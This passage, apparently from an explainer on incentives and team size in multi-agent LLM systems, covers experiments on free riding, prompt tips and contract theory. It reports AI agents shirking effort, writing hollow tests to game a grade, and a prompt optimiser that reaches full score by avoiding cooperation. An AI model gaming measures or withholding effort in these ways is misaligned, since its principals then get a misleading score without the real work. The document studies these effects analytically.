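Malenfant then held the query cost at 0.10 and varied the reward for team success. Sol never queried when this reward was 0.20, but queried 66.7% of the time at 0.30, 90.0% at 0.40 and always at 0.50 and above. Opus rose from 2.2% at 0.20 to 88.9% at 0.40. Fable hardly responded until the reward reached 0.50. It queried 67.8% of the time at 0.80, but its teams still never succeeded. Nemotron and Muse queried more with the largest reward than with none, by 39 and 30 percentage points, though their rates sometimes fell as the reward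 rose. A larger reward for team success increased querying in all five models, at least when the prompt stated the reward.

For four of the models, Malenfant also increased the group from two agents to ten. Sol's query rate fell only slightly, from 100% to 96.0%. Its ten-agent teams succeeded 68.9% of the time, which is close to the rate expected when all ten agents must be right and each is right 96% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Nemotron's query rate stayed between about 37% and 50%, with no clear trend. Muse's fell from 47.8% to 17.6%, again mostly because of malformed moves.

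Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% to 14.7% as its teams grew, and its teams never succeeded with six or more agents. This resembles free riding, which usually happens because each member's share of the reward shrinks as the team grows. Here, though, each agent's reward for team success stays at 0.50 whatever the team size. Larger teams instead make each agent depend more on the others. In a team of two, querying is worthwhile if the partner is more than 90% likely to query, while in a team of ten, each of the other nine has to be about 98.8% likely to do so. Opus may have queried less because it doubted that the other agents would query.

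Many smaller models failed simply because they were bad at the task. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop, queried 77.8% of the time, but only 9.2% of the possible warnings led to a correct choice. An agent that picked valid moves at random succeeded more often than eleven of the fourteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A principal who saw only these teams' results could easily mistake incompetence for shirking.

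The game is a narrow test of effort. Each player makes one choice between two moves, with the price of effort stated to two decimal places, whereas the payments agent decides how many tests to write without being given a price. The game's warnings have consequences only because its rules assign them. Still, there is some evidence that such games are informative. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses models' behaviour in cooperation games, including one in which a single poor contribution can destroy the whole output, to predict how well they perform as teams on scientific work. Free riding also appears in public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free riders in these games.

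### Promises, threats and plain instructions

Outside such games, the obvious way to give a running agent an incentive is to promise it a reward. A social media post popularized the idea by claiming that language models give better answers when users offer a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it early by promising GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tips of $1 to $1,000. Newer experiments suggest that such promises do little to improve the work.

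In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and copying distorted text. Some prompts promised $0.50 per correct answer, and others said there was no payment. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the model it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% either way.

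Belotti and colleagues conclude that these models have "no effort margin to adjust", because a model always does as much as its architecture allows. Their experiment can't establish this, because they capped every answer at 2,048 tokens and set the models with adjustable reasoning to high effort, which left little room for a bonus to increase effort. Four of the eight tasks were also so easy that average accuracy was already 90% or higher.

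Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models can do better work when a prompt calls for it. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to rank each model's preferences. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

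Offering the model an outcome it ranked highly made no measurable difference. A panel of language models, which did not know which outcome was offered for each entry, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. Telling the model that the competition was important and that it had to perform well was far more effective, with the panel preferring that work 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and the panel preferred that work 61.2% of the time. Some of the gain from telling the model to perform well may be due to length, since this made incident reports about 66 words longer and the panel tended to favour longer texts.

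It seems easier to make a model work less than to make it work harder. When winning would fund something harmful, the panel preferred the resulting work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Promising $1,000 or threatening punishment raised the models' self-reported motivation and made them more likely to pick a task over an alternative. Neither consistently improved the work. But when the prompt described the task as meaningless, all five models wrote less and did worse.

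These results are compatible with the strong response to payoffs in Malenfant's game, where the payoffs defined the task and a model that ignored them was playing badly. A tip is only mentioned alongside the task and doesn't change what makes an incident report good. For the clinic, this suggests that the user should tell the payments agent which tests to run and why they matter. Promising it a larger share of the grade is less likely to help.

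### Which assumptions about workers carry over

The evidence that people free ride is older and much broader. In *Social Loafing* (1993), Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies and found that people generally put in less effort when they work collectively than when they work alone. The effect depended strongly on whether anyone could evaluate each person's contribution, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, and whether the task meant something to them. Holmström's model explains why evaluation matters but does not include the task's meaning.

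In *Information Asymmetry and the Productivity of Information Workers*, Fitoussi, MacCrory and Pinsonneault looked for free riding in a setting closer to the clinic project. They followed 143 employees of a multinational software company for a year and a half. In their model, workers share output equally and effort is proportional to N^(1/ρ − 2), where N is the number of colleagues with similar skills and ρ measures how easily one can replace another. Doubling N halves each worker's effort if colleagues are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) and makes no difference if ρ is ½. In the data, teams whose members had overlapping skills lost more to free riding, as the model predicts. Analysts, programmers and trainers have no common measure of output, so the researchers had to infer productivity from absences, which is an imperfect measure because people also miss work when they are ill.

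Five copies of one model have exactly the same skills, so they would be especially prone to free riding if they responded to rewards as these employees did. Fitoussi and colleagues recommend assigning each task to a particular person, so that a manager can tell when someone else is doing it. The clinic's agents already have one module each.

Fitoussi and colleagues found no sign that coworkers' productivity influenced an employee's own. Language models may be more sensitive to their peers, though in a different way. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes "cognitive loafing", in which a model goes along with the group instead of reasoning for itself, and puts the threshold for this at about two. The model may save tokens this way, but it isn't necessarily responding to a reward. If the cause is deference, raising its share of the reward wouldn't help, but hiding the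 other agents' answers might.

People tire as they work, and they improve with practice. Belotti and colleagues point out that separate calls to a model are independent, so its accuracy stays flat over a session. They suggest that researchers could use this flat accuracy to catch participants who let a model do their tasks. An agent can still get worse during a single long run as its context window fills up. Neither rest nor a bonus would empty the window, so the remedy is to start the agent afresh with a good summary.

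Workers who depend on their wages want extra pay for accepting an uncertain income, which limits how closely employers can tie pay to results. Standard training maximises an AI agent's average score, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a guaranteed score of 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. For AI agents, risk aversion is therefore mainly a modelling device.

An employee can quit, and most employers can't charge workers for a bad result. The miner in Rauba and colleagues' example needed a bonus worth 30 units of utility, because the wage could not fall below zero. A designer training a policy could set the reward at 15 for gold and −15 for no gold, which creates the same difference without spending any money. The fixed payment a in Ray's formula w = a + by is also unnecessary in training, because its purpose is to get a worker to accept the job, and a policy can't refuse. But a company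 that hires out agents can refuse a job, so a principal who hires agents from one still has to cover its costs.

Reputation matters more to an AI agent's provider than to the agent itself. Employees work hard partly because a bad reference would hurt them later. An agent with no memory between runs has nothing comparable at stake, but its provider loses customers if people learn that the model skips tests. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen therefore argue that the analysis must include the provider's interests as well as the agent's.

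Chen and colleagues argue for fair contracts partly because workers who feel underpaid reduce their effort. During training, an agent normally doesn't see the other agents' scores, so Winter's unequal rewards can't discourage it. But a model that has learned from human writing how underpaid people behave might reduce its effort if a prompt lists everyone's rewards.

### Training rewards and identical copies

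A training reward is just a number, so the designer can give every agent the whole team reward. In the earlier example of ten agents whose efforts add up, equal division led each agent to supply a tenth of the efficient effort. If the designer instead scores each agent on the team's entire output Y minus that agent's own effort cost, e²/2, each agent maximises its score by choosing the efficient effort, e = 1. The surplus rises from 0.95 to 5.

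If these rewards were wages, an employer would have to pay out 100 for an output of 10. Scores don't have to be funded from the output, so the designer can avoid the limit in Holmström's theorem without knowing the efficient output in advance.

Giving everyone the full reward can also remove a bad equilibrium. Winter's principal had to promise one agent 0.4 and the other 0.2 to ensure that both would test. If each agent receives 1 for success, testing raises its expected reward by at least 0.25 whatever the other does, which is more than the 0.1 cost of testing. This doesn't work when one agent's effort achieves nothing without the other's. In Malenfant's game, a single query never brings team success, so both agents answering their own questions remains an equilibrium however large the team reward is.

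A shared score gives each agent a weak learning signal. If ten agents' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, nine tenths of the variation in each agent's score comes from the other nine, so training needs many more runs to detect whether one agent's tests helped. Estimating how much each agent contributed to a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem.

The problem also changes when the agents are copies of a single policy. Suppose all five clinic agents are copies, and each faces the payments agent's original choice, in which an agent loses two points and saves four if it is the only one to skip the tests. If all five skip, the grade falls by 50, so each loses ten points and still saves only four. Holmström's proof relies on one agent changing its effort while the others keep theirs the same, but a training update changes all five copies at once because they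 share the same parameters.

Whether this prevents free riding depends on how training assigns rewards to actions. If training reinforces whatever raised a copy's own reward, then in some runs one copy will skip its tests and gain two points, which makes skipping more likely in every copy. Eventually all five skip, and each is six points worse off than before. If training instead scores each copy's actions by their effect on the whole team, skipping loses ten points and saves four, so the copies keep testing. If the agents came from five different companies, each company could retrain its own agent separately, and the free-rider problem would return.

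An agent's training determines what it responds to at run time. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as an advantage because people can program an agent's "utility" or have it learned, which gives them more control than an employer has over what employees want. But it also makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict from the rewards alone. An employer can assume that most new recruits care about money, whereas a user who replaces Sol with Fable may get the opposite behaviour from the same rewards, even though both agents interpret the payoffs equally well.

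### When stronger rewards buy a better score and nothing else

Agents that do respond to rewards may respond in the wrong way. Suppose the clinic's grade includes marks for the number of tests, and the payments agent has time to write only one kind. It can write real tests, which add ten points to the grade and lower its own payoff by four, or hollow tests that any code would pass, which add eight points and lower its payoff by one.

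With a tenth of the grade, neither hollow nor real tests are worth the effort, so the agent writes none. With a fifth, it writes hollow tests, which earn it 1.6 points for 1 point of effort, because real tests would earn only 2 points for 4 points of effort. Even with the full grade, it would net 7 points from hollow tests and 6 from real ones. Increasing the reward therefore leads the agent to game the measure, and no share of the grade will get it to write real tests. If better grading reduces the value of hollow tests to 2 points, the agent writes real ones once its share exceeds two fifths, so the user needs both an accurate measure and a strong reward.

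Malenfant's game produced a clear case of gaming. In the standard version, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, although the instructions didn't mention this. When Malenfant used a program to rewrite Muse's prompts for a higher score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, because the new prompts told Muse to avoid the top option and take the next best. Anyone who saw only the team's results would have concluded that Muse had learned to cooperate. The reward was no larger than before, so this case is evidence about the effect of harder optimisation, not of stronger rewards.

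## Choosing team size and reward strength together

When the grade on a joint task becomes less reliable, a principal can weaken the rewards that depend on it, use fewer agents, or do both. Ray analyses the two choices together and finds that, under certain conditions, the principal should change only the number of agents.

### The benchmark model

Ray's team has n identical agents. Each chooses an effort e, which costs it ½ce², and the principal sells each unit of output at a price q. The principal can't see effort, only a measure of the total:

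y = e₁ + … + eₙ + ε.

Here ε is a random error with mean zero and variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the basic level of measurement noise and G(n) describes how the variance grows with team size. Ray assumes that the variance grows more than proportionally, so doubling the team more than doubles the variance. He reasons that larger teams are harder to assess because their agents adapt independently and have problems with coordination and communication.

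Each agent receives a + by. The agents are risk-averse, and each values an uncertain reward at its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. An agent's payoff is therefore

a + b(e₁ + … + eₙ) − (r/2)b²G(n)σ² − ½ce².

One more unit of effort raises the agent's expected reward by b and its cost by ce, so it chooses e = b/c. This choice doesn't depend on what the other agents do.

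The principal sets the fixed amount a just high enough for the agent to accept the job. It therefore has to cover the agent's effort cost and also a risk premium, the extra pay that makes up for an uncertain reward. From each agent it keeps

qe − ½ce² − (r/2)b²G(n)σ².

Substituting e = b/c and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives q/c − b/c − rbG(n)σ² = 0, so the best reward strength is

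b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

Without noise, the reward strength b equals q and effort is efficient. Noise adds a risk premium that rises with the square of b, so the principal chooses weaker rewards and gets less effort.

At the best b, the principal keeps qb/(2c) per agent. Its total profit is nq²/(2c[1 + rcG(n)σ²]). An additional agent adds its own effort but also adds noise to every other agent's reward. Profit is highest where these effects balance:

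nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²).

The left side rises with n, so there is exactly one solution. More noise, more risk aversion or costlier effort lowers the right side, which makes the best team smaller. The price q doesn't appear in the equation. If the output becomes twice as valuable, the principal should double b and keep the same number of agents.

### Why the reward strength can stay the same

Suppose that G is a power function, G(n) = Anᵞ, with γ greater than 1. Then nG′(n) = γG(n), and the condition for team size becomes rcG(n)σ² = 1/(γ − 1). The left side is the same term that appears in the formula for b. Whatever the noise, the principal adjusts the team until this term returns to the same value, so

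b = q(γ − 1)/γ.

This is Ray's invariance result. The best reward strength depends on the price and on how fast noise grows with team size, but not on σ², r or c. Those three parameters affect only the best team size, which is [1/((γ − 1)Arcσ²)]^(1/γ).

The table shows the best reward strength and the resulting profit for several team sizes when q, c and A are 1 and γ is 2.

| Agents | b when rσ² = 0.01 | Profit | b when rσ² = 0.04 | Profit |
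|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

At the lower noise level, the best team has ten agents and the reward strength b is 0.5. When the noise variance quadruples, the best team has five agents and b is still 0.5. If the principal keeps ten agents, it has to reduce b to 0.2, and its profit is 1.0 instead of the 1.25 it would earn with five.

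Ray concludes that changing the team size is generally more effective than changing the rewards, but in this example the advantage is small. A principal that kept ten agents at b = 0.5 after the noise rose would lose 1.25, because each agent would bring in 0.5 and cost 0.625. Weakening the rewards alone turns this loss into a profit of 1.0, and that improvement is nine tenths of what the best response achieves. If a designer can't easily change the number of agents, perhaps because the task has a fixed number of parts, weaker rewards are a good substitute.

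Exact invariance also requires identical agents. In the ten-agent team at the lower noise level, an agent whose effort is twice as costly (c = 2) should have b = ⅓ instead of ½. Ray accepts that invariance is unlikely to hold exactly for such mixed teams. He has no formula for their best size, but conjectures that it still falls as noise or risk aversion rises.

### How fast noise grows with the team

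The existence of a best team size depends on the assumption that noise grows more than proportionally with the number of agents. Suppose the user grades each agent's part separately and adds up the marks, and the errors in the marks are independent. The variance of the total is then proportional to the number of agents, so G(n) = n. With the numbers above and rσ² = 0.01, profit is n/(2 + 0.02n), which keeps rising towards 50 as the team grows, so there is no best team size.

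The result changes if the errors are correlated. If the errors in any two marks have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is σ²[(1 − ρ)n + ρn²]. Perfect correlation gives n²σ², the case in the table. This could happen if a single grader misread the specification and made the same mistake about every module, so that none of the errors cancelled out.

When the correlation is between zero and one, G isn't a power function, so b changes a little with noise. With a correlation of 0.25, the best team at the lower noise level has 20 agents and a b of about 0.47. When the variance quadruples, the best team has ten agents and b falls to about 0.43. If the team stayed at 20, b would fall to about 0.18. Ray proves that, under his assumptions, the best reward strength always responds less to noise when the principal can adjust the team than when the team is fixed. It stays constant only if G is a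 power function.

Errors can also offset one another. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2014) studies agents whose rewards depend on an ongoing relationship. When the principal can observe only total output, the best scheme pays every agent a bonus if the total exceeds a threshold. Kvaløy and Olsen find that a team's efficiency may increase considerably with its size if the agents' outputs are negatively correlated, so that one agent tends to do well when another does badly. The total is then steadier than the individual outputs, so a larger team may be easier to assess, the opposite of what Ray assumes.

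Ray gives no measurements of γ for AI agents, and his simulations only plot the formulas for different parameter values. Yet the recommendation is very sensitive to γ. At the lower noise level, the best team has about four agents with b = 0.67 if γ is 3, ten agents with b = 0.5 if γ is 2, and about 34 agents with b = 0.33 if γ is 1.5. To use the model, a designer would have to estimate γ by repeatedly grading teams of different sizes and seeing how much the grades varied.

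### Why free riding doesn't limit the team

The payments agent skipped its tests because it received only a fifth of the benefit. This problem does not arise in Ray's model, so it does not limit team size there. The principal sets each agent's b separately, and the agents' shares of the output don't have to sum to one.

In the best team of ten, each agent's reward rises by 0.5 for every extra unit of measured output, so the principal pays out 5 in total for each extra unit, which it sells for 1. It can afford this only because the fixed payments are negative. Each agent supplies an effort of 0.5, so expected output is 5 and each agent's expected bonus is 2.5. An agent's effort cost and risk premium are 0.125 each, so it needs expected pay of 0.25 to accept the job. Its fixed payment is therefore 0.25 − 2.5 = −2.25. In effect, the ten agents together pay the principal 22.5 before starting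 work on a project expected to earn 5.

If the agents can't pay anything in advance, free riding returns. With a fixed payment of zero, the principal keeps nb(1 − nb), which is highest when the agents' shares sum to one half. For ten agents, b is then 0.05 and profit is 0.25, a tenth of what it was. The maximum profit is 0.25 whatever the team size, so the principal gains nothing from a larger team.

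Large negative payments also give the principal a reason to want a bad result. Once the ten agents have accepted the contract, a one-unit fall in output costs the principal one unit in sales but saves it five in bonuses. This is a version of Eswaran and Kotwal's objection to Holmström's outsider. If the principal also does the grading, it can report a lower grade without having to sabotage the work.

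A user who trains all the agents mostly avoids these difficulties, because training scores don't have to be funded from the output. But a company that hired out an agent for an expected net payment of 0.25 would be unlikely to put down a deposit of 2.25 first.

Ray states that his findings still hold when each agent's reward depends on a measure of its own performance. If that measure has the same noise variance, G(n)σ², every formula stays the same. The team is therefore not limited by the principal's inability to tell the agents apart. Ray also states that the findings extend to agents whose work is complementary, as it is in the clinic project.

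The limit on team size comes entirely from noise and risk aversion. If r is zero, the risk premium disappears, full-strength rewards (b = q) are optimal, and each additional agent adds 0.5 to profit, no matter how many there already are. This may be the more realistic case for AI agents, since standard training doesn't make them risk-averse. In practice, the limit would then have to come from something the model leaves out, such as a lack of useful work for another agent.

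### Risk aversion as a preference for safety

The theory depends heavily on risk aversion, so Ray needs to explain why AI agents would be risk-averse. One of his suggestions is that a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's computing budget and shut it down. This is plausible for an agent that pays for its own computing out of its rewards, but such an agent would have little reason to avoid variation in its payoff while its budget was large.

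Ray also interprets r as a preference for safety, where a higher r represents an AI developer that puts more weight on safety relative to innovation. Such a developer uses smaller teams and earns lower profits. In the extension where a supervisor measures the team's output, the developer also chooses less monitoring. Ray finds the reduced monitoring surprising. He explains that a large team has more possible failures, so a safety-minded principal uses fewer agents, and a smaller team needs less supervision.

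The interpretation doesn't fit the equations. The parameter r multiplies the variance of an agent's reward, and that variance comes only from errors in measuring the team's output. The model doesn't include harm. An agent that reliably leaked patient records might have a perfectly steady score, while a careful agent's score would vary if its grader were erratic. The penalty also applies equally to unexpectedly high and unexpectedly low scores.

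The model also assigns risk aversion to the wrong party. Safety matters to the user, the clinic's patients and the public, but Ray's principal doesn't mind risk and cares about r only because it has to compensate the agents for bearing risk. A designer who trains agents, unlike an employer, can influence how they respond to risk, and in Ray's model would want r to be as low as possible. With γ at 2, reducing r to a quarter of its value doubles both the best team size and the profit.

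Subtracting expected harm from the principal's profit would account for safety more directly. Suppose the agents are not risk-averse, and a team of n agents causes expected damage worth 0.025n². Each agent adds 0.5 before the damage, so the best team again has ten agents and yields 2.5. But b is now 1 instead of 0.5, because weakening the rewards would reduce output without making anyone safer. If the damage were twice as great, the best team would have five agents, and b would still be 1.

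This version supports Ray's advice to use fewer agents where harm is likely, as in his example of sending fewer drones into environmentally sensitive areas. It doesn't support halving the reward strength. Weaker rewards would help if the rewards themselves caused the harm, for instance by encouraging the payments agent to write hollow tests. Ray's model can't represent this because it includes only one kind of effort, which is always useful.

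### The earlier version for human firms

*Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2008) used the same kind of model to analyse team size, monitoring and incentive contracts together in human organisations. It found that the best level of performance pay changes less with the environment than standard theory predicts, and sometimes doesn't change at all.

Standard theory predicts that employers will tie pay less closely to performance where performance is harder to measure, since workers then need a larger risk premium. Researchers have found little evidence of this trade-off in human firms. Liang and colleagues use their result to offer an explanation. Firms with noisy measures may respond by using smaller teams and leave their bonus rates alone. A comparison of bonus rates across firms would then show little effect of noise, even though noise had affected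 team size.

No comparable puzzle exists for AI agents, because nobody has much data on how strongly designers reward them. The AI version keeps the main results but gives the symbols new meanings. The effort cost c becomes the price of computing, and r a preference for safety. A and γ describe the software that monitors the agents. Ray suggests that general progress in language models lowers A, while better reasoning or coordination lowers γ.

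Ray claims that invariance is "distinctive to decentralized AI teams", but the 2008 paper had already reported it for human organisations. He also describes AI agents as self-learning, yet each agent in the model makes a single choice, e = b/c, and learns nothing. A model of learning would have to include the credit assignment problem, which also gets harder as the team grows.

The new meanings produce some predictions, though the formulas don't always match Ray's account of them. In the formulas, a fall in γ reduces each worker agent's effort, whereas Ray writes that it increases it. Because b is q(γ − 1)/γ, a fall in γ from 2 to 1.5 reduces b, and therefore each agent's effort, from 0.5 to about 0.33. Output rises from 5 to about 11 only because the best team grows from ten agents to about 34. When computing gets cheaper (c falls), the best b stays the same, but each agent does more work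 for it and the team grows.

### When more risk calls for a larger team

Other assumptions reverse Ray's main prediction. Fu, Subramanian and Venkateswaran (2016), in *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production*, find that the best team is larger when the project is riskier, and smaller when the project is more profitable or monitoring takes up a larger proportion of output. As in Ray's formula for a fixed team, the best rewards are weaker when risk is higher. But adjusting the team size makes rewards more sensitive to risk in their model, and less sensitive in Ray's.

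Fu and colleagues include free riding, which Ray's model lacks. An example much simpler than their model shows how free riding can change the direction of the result. Suppose n agents share the whole output equally, so each receives 1/n of it and chooses an effort of 1/n. Total output is 1, as in the earlier example of free riding. The project's value also varies, with variance S², for reasons unrelated to the number of agents, such as the clinic changing its booking rules just before the program is finished. Each agent costs 0.02 to monitor.

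The total effort cost is 1/(2n) and the total risk premium is rS²/(2n). The surplus is therefore

1 − (1 + rS²)/(2n) − 0.02n.

If there is no risk, the best team has five agents and produces a surplus of 0.8. If rS² is 3, the best team has ten agents and produces a surplus of 0.6, while a team of five would produce only 0.5. The larger team helps because it spreads the risk. With twice as many agents, each has half the share and needs a quarter of the risk premium, so the total premium is half as large. The private share falls from 0.2 to 0.1 only because the team has grown.

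The example also reproduces the effect of profitability if the cost of monitoring stays in proportion to output. If the price of output doubles and S² stays the same, the best team shrinks from ten agents to seven, because the risk is then small compared with the value of the work.

Whether more risk favors a larger or smaller team depends on how fast the noise grows with the number of agents. Suppose the agents still share the whole output, but the variance is G(n)σ², with G(n) = nᵞ. The total risk premium is then proportional to n raised to the power γ − 1. If the variance grows more slowly than the team (γ < 1), adding agents reduces the premium, so more risk makes the best team larger. If the variance grows in proportion to the team (γ = 1), risk has no effect on the best size. If it grows faster (γ > 1), as Ray assumes, more risk makes the best team smaller, even though these agents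 free ride.

A user choosing the team size has to know where the uncertainty comes from. If adding agents increases grading errors, that is a reason to use fewer. A late change to the clinic's booking rules is equally likely with five agents or ten, so that risk could be a reason to use more agents and spread it among them. Both reasons apply only to agents that dislike risk, which excludes agents trained only to achieve a high average score.

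The evidence for Fu and colleagues' predictions comes from human firms. They point out that firm-specific risk has risen over time, average corporate earnings have declined and organisations have become flatter. They also cite evidence that information technology likely to make monitoring easier leads to larger teams, and that firms with more intangible assets, whose work is probably harder to monitor, are smaller. These patterns fit the model, but many other things changed in the same firms over the same period. The evidence on monitoring is more relevant to AI teams, where better logs and automated checks could have the same effect.

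### Limits that have nothing to do with risk

Some theories predict a best team size without assuming noise or risk aversion. *Teamwork Efficiency and Company Size* (Galashin and Popov, 2015) deliberately leaves out the costs of monitoring and management. It defines a teamwork efficiency function h(N), which compares what N workers achieve together with what one worker achieves alone, when everyone supplies the same effort. If h(10) is 10, ten workers achieve as much together as they would separately. If h(10) is 7, they lose three workers' worth of effort by working together.

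Suppose h(N) = N − N²/30, so that each agent loses a thirtieth of its effectiveness for every member of the team. Output is h(N) times the effort e that each agent supplies, and effort again costs ½e². If a principal can get every agent to supply the efficient effort, the surplus is h(N)²/(2N), which is highest with ten agents. If the agents instead share the output equally and choose their own effort, they free ride, and the surplus is highest with three agents. Both cases have the same technology and no risk, so the difference in team size comes entirely from incentives.

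Galashin and Popov warn against generalising from examples like this one, because equal-share partnerships are not always smaller than firms whose owner sets efficient contracts. Which is larger depends on how returns to effort and to teamwork change as the group grows. Galashin and Popov also cite research showing that free riding need not reduce each worker's effort as the team grows if workers' efforts are complementary enough. For example, a payments agent may work harder in a larger team, even though its share is smaller, if its module is useless without four others and makes those four more valuable.

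Reliability can limit team size too. Galashin and Popov describe a theory that Michael Kremer published in 1993 as the closest to their own. In Kremer's theory, a product that involves more tasks is more valuable, but each additional worker could spoil it. If the value of the product is proportional to the number of agents, n, and each does its part correctly with probability p, the expected value is proportional to npⁿ. This is highest for a team of nine or ten if agents are right 90% of the time, and for a team of 99 or 100 if they are right 99% of the time. More reliable agents therefore justify much larger teams, whatever their attitude to risk or reward.

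*Projects and Team Dynamics* (Georgiadis, 2015) finds that a manager should choose a smaller team when a project is likely to take longer, and should reward its members only when they complete it. *Profit sharing and monitoring in partnerships* (Huddart and Liang, 2005) studies the best size for a partnership of risk-averse professionals who can neglect both their own work and their duty to monitor one another. These partners have no principal to collect deposits or absorb a loss, so they can't avoid free riding the way Ray's agents do.

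For a user who owns all the agents, h(N) and p are probably more useful than r. The user can estimate them by giving the same task to teams of different sizes and recording each team's performance, without deciding whether an AI agent dislikes risk.

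## What happens as AI teams grow: the measurements

Researchers have begun to give the same tasks to AI teams of different sizes and compare the results. Each extra agent usually adds less than the one before. The cause could be redundancy, coordination overhead or reduced effort, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose the clinic's user adds a sixth agent and the program barely improves. The grade alone can't show why. If the new agent makes the same mistakes as the other five, a different model might help. If combining its work with the others' took as much effort as it saved, the user should divide the job differently or use fewer agents. If each agent did less because the team was larger, as in Holmström's theory, the user may need to change the agents' rewards.

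### Redundancy and effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied redundancy by giving up to 30 agents the same question. They measured effective team size, the number of independent agents that would supply as much independent evidence as the actual team. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is ρ, a team of N agents has an effective size of

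N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Leslie Kish derived this correction in 1965 for surveys whose respondents come in similar clusters. If ρ is zero, thirty agents count as thirty independent ones, and if ρ is one, they count as one. If ρ stays at 0.85 as the team grows, two agents count as 1.08, thirty count as 30/25.65, or about 1.17, and no team can count as more than 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

Redundancy largely removes the benefit of voting. If thirty independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 99% of the time. If the thirty are so redundant that they are equivalent to only 1.2 independent agents, the vote is barely better than asking one agent.

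Adding agents would be more useful if the correlation fell as the team grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore model it as ρ = cN^(−β) and estimate c and β from the data. If β is zero, the correlation is constant and the effective size can't exceed 1/c, which they call a hard ceiling. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. With β at 0.25, a large team has to become sixteen times larger to double its effective size. If β is one or more, the effective size eventually grows in proportion to the number of agents.

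They estimated c and β for 44 combinations of model, task and type of communication. Most of the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and came from the open-weight Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. The tasks were difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and mathematical word problems (GSM-Hard). Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice. The team's answer was the most common one.

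In the debate condition, agents saw one another's answers before revising their own. In a self-correction control, each agent saw only its own previous answer, formatted as a message from a teammate. In a noise control, each agent saw answers to unrelated questions. If accuracy improves as much under self-correction as under debate, the improvement can't be due to what teammates wrote. The table gives the results for thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

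| Task | Effective size: debate | Effective size: self-correction | Effective size: noise | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 26.4% | 28.2% |

Debate was not significantly more accurate than self-correction on any task. On GSM-Hard, revising answers nearly tripled accuracy from about 10%, but the agents did just as well when they reconsidered only their own answers.

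The agents did learn from one another. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one about 18 times as often as from right to wrong. But they also converged on the same answer, whether or not it was right. On 48% of the GPQA questions, all thirty debating agents ended with the same wrong answer, which no method of counting votes can correct.

The effective sizes in the table measure how varied the answers are, not whether they are correct. Thirty different wrong answers would count as thirty agents. This is why self-correcting teams could have an effective size of 6.10 on GSM-Hard, more than three times that of debating teams, but be only about as accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often agents were right or wrong on the same questions. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B teams had a hard ceiling of between about 1.1 and 1.6 agents in every condition.

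### Mixing models and limiting discussion

Bertalanič and Fortuna then built teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. Mixing model families raised the estimated ceiling from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.24 to 1.80 on GPQA and from 1.74 to 2.85 on GSM-Hard. They conclude that mixing models raises the ceiling, while changing how the agents communicate doesn't.

A team of thirty agents using a mix of models had an effective size of only 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, compared with the fitted curve's prediction of about 1.80. A team from a single model family reached 1.37 when its agents saw unrelated answers, so changing the communication increased the variety of answers just as much as mixing models did. But self-correction produced more varied answers than debate without making the team significantly more accurate. Mixing models made answers more varied even when the agents debated,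 but this helps only if the models are good enough that one of their answers is right.

Letting the agents read fewer of one another's answers mostly delays convergence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each answer that an agent reads removes a fraction α of the remaining disagreement. If each agent reads k answers in each of τ rounds, and the correlation starts at ρ₀, it ends at about

1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ).

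Only the product kτ, the total number of answers an agent reads, matters. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.05, reading twelve answers raises the correlation to about 0.73, whether the agent reads four in each of three rounds or two in each of six. On GSM-Hard, ten agents reached a final agreement between 0.66 and 0.69 under both schedules. The rule was less accurate when agents read only a few answers. The model predicts a hard ceiling because the number of agents doesn't appear in the formula.

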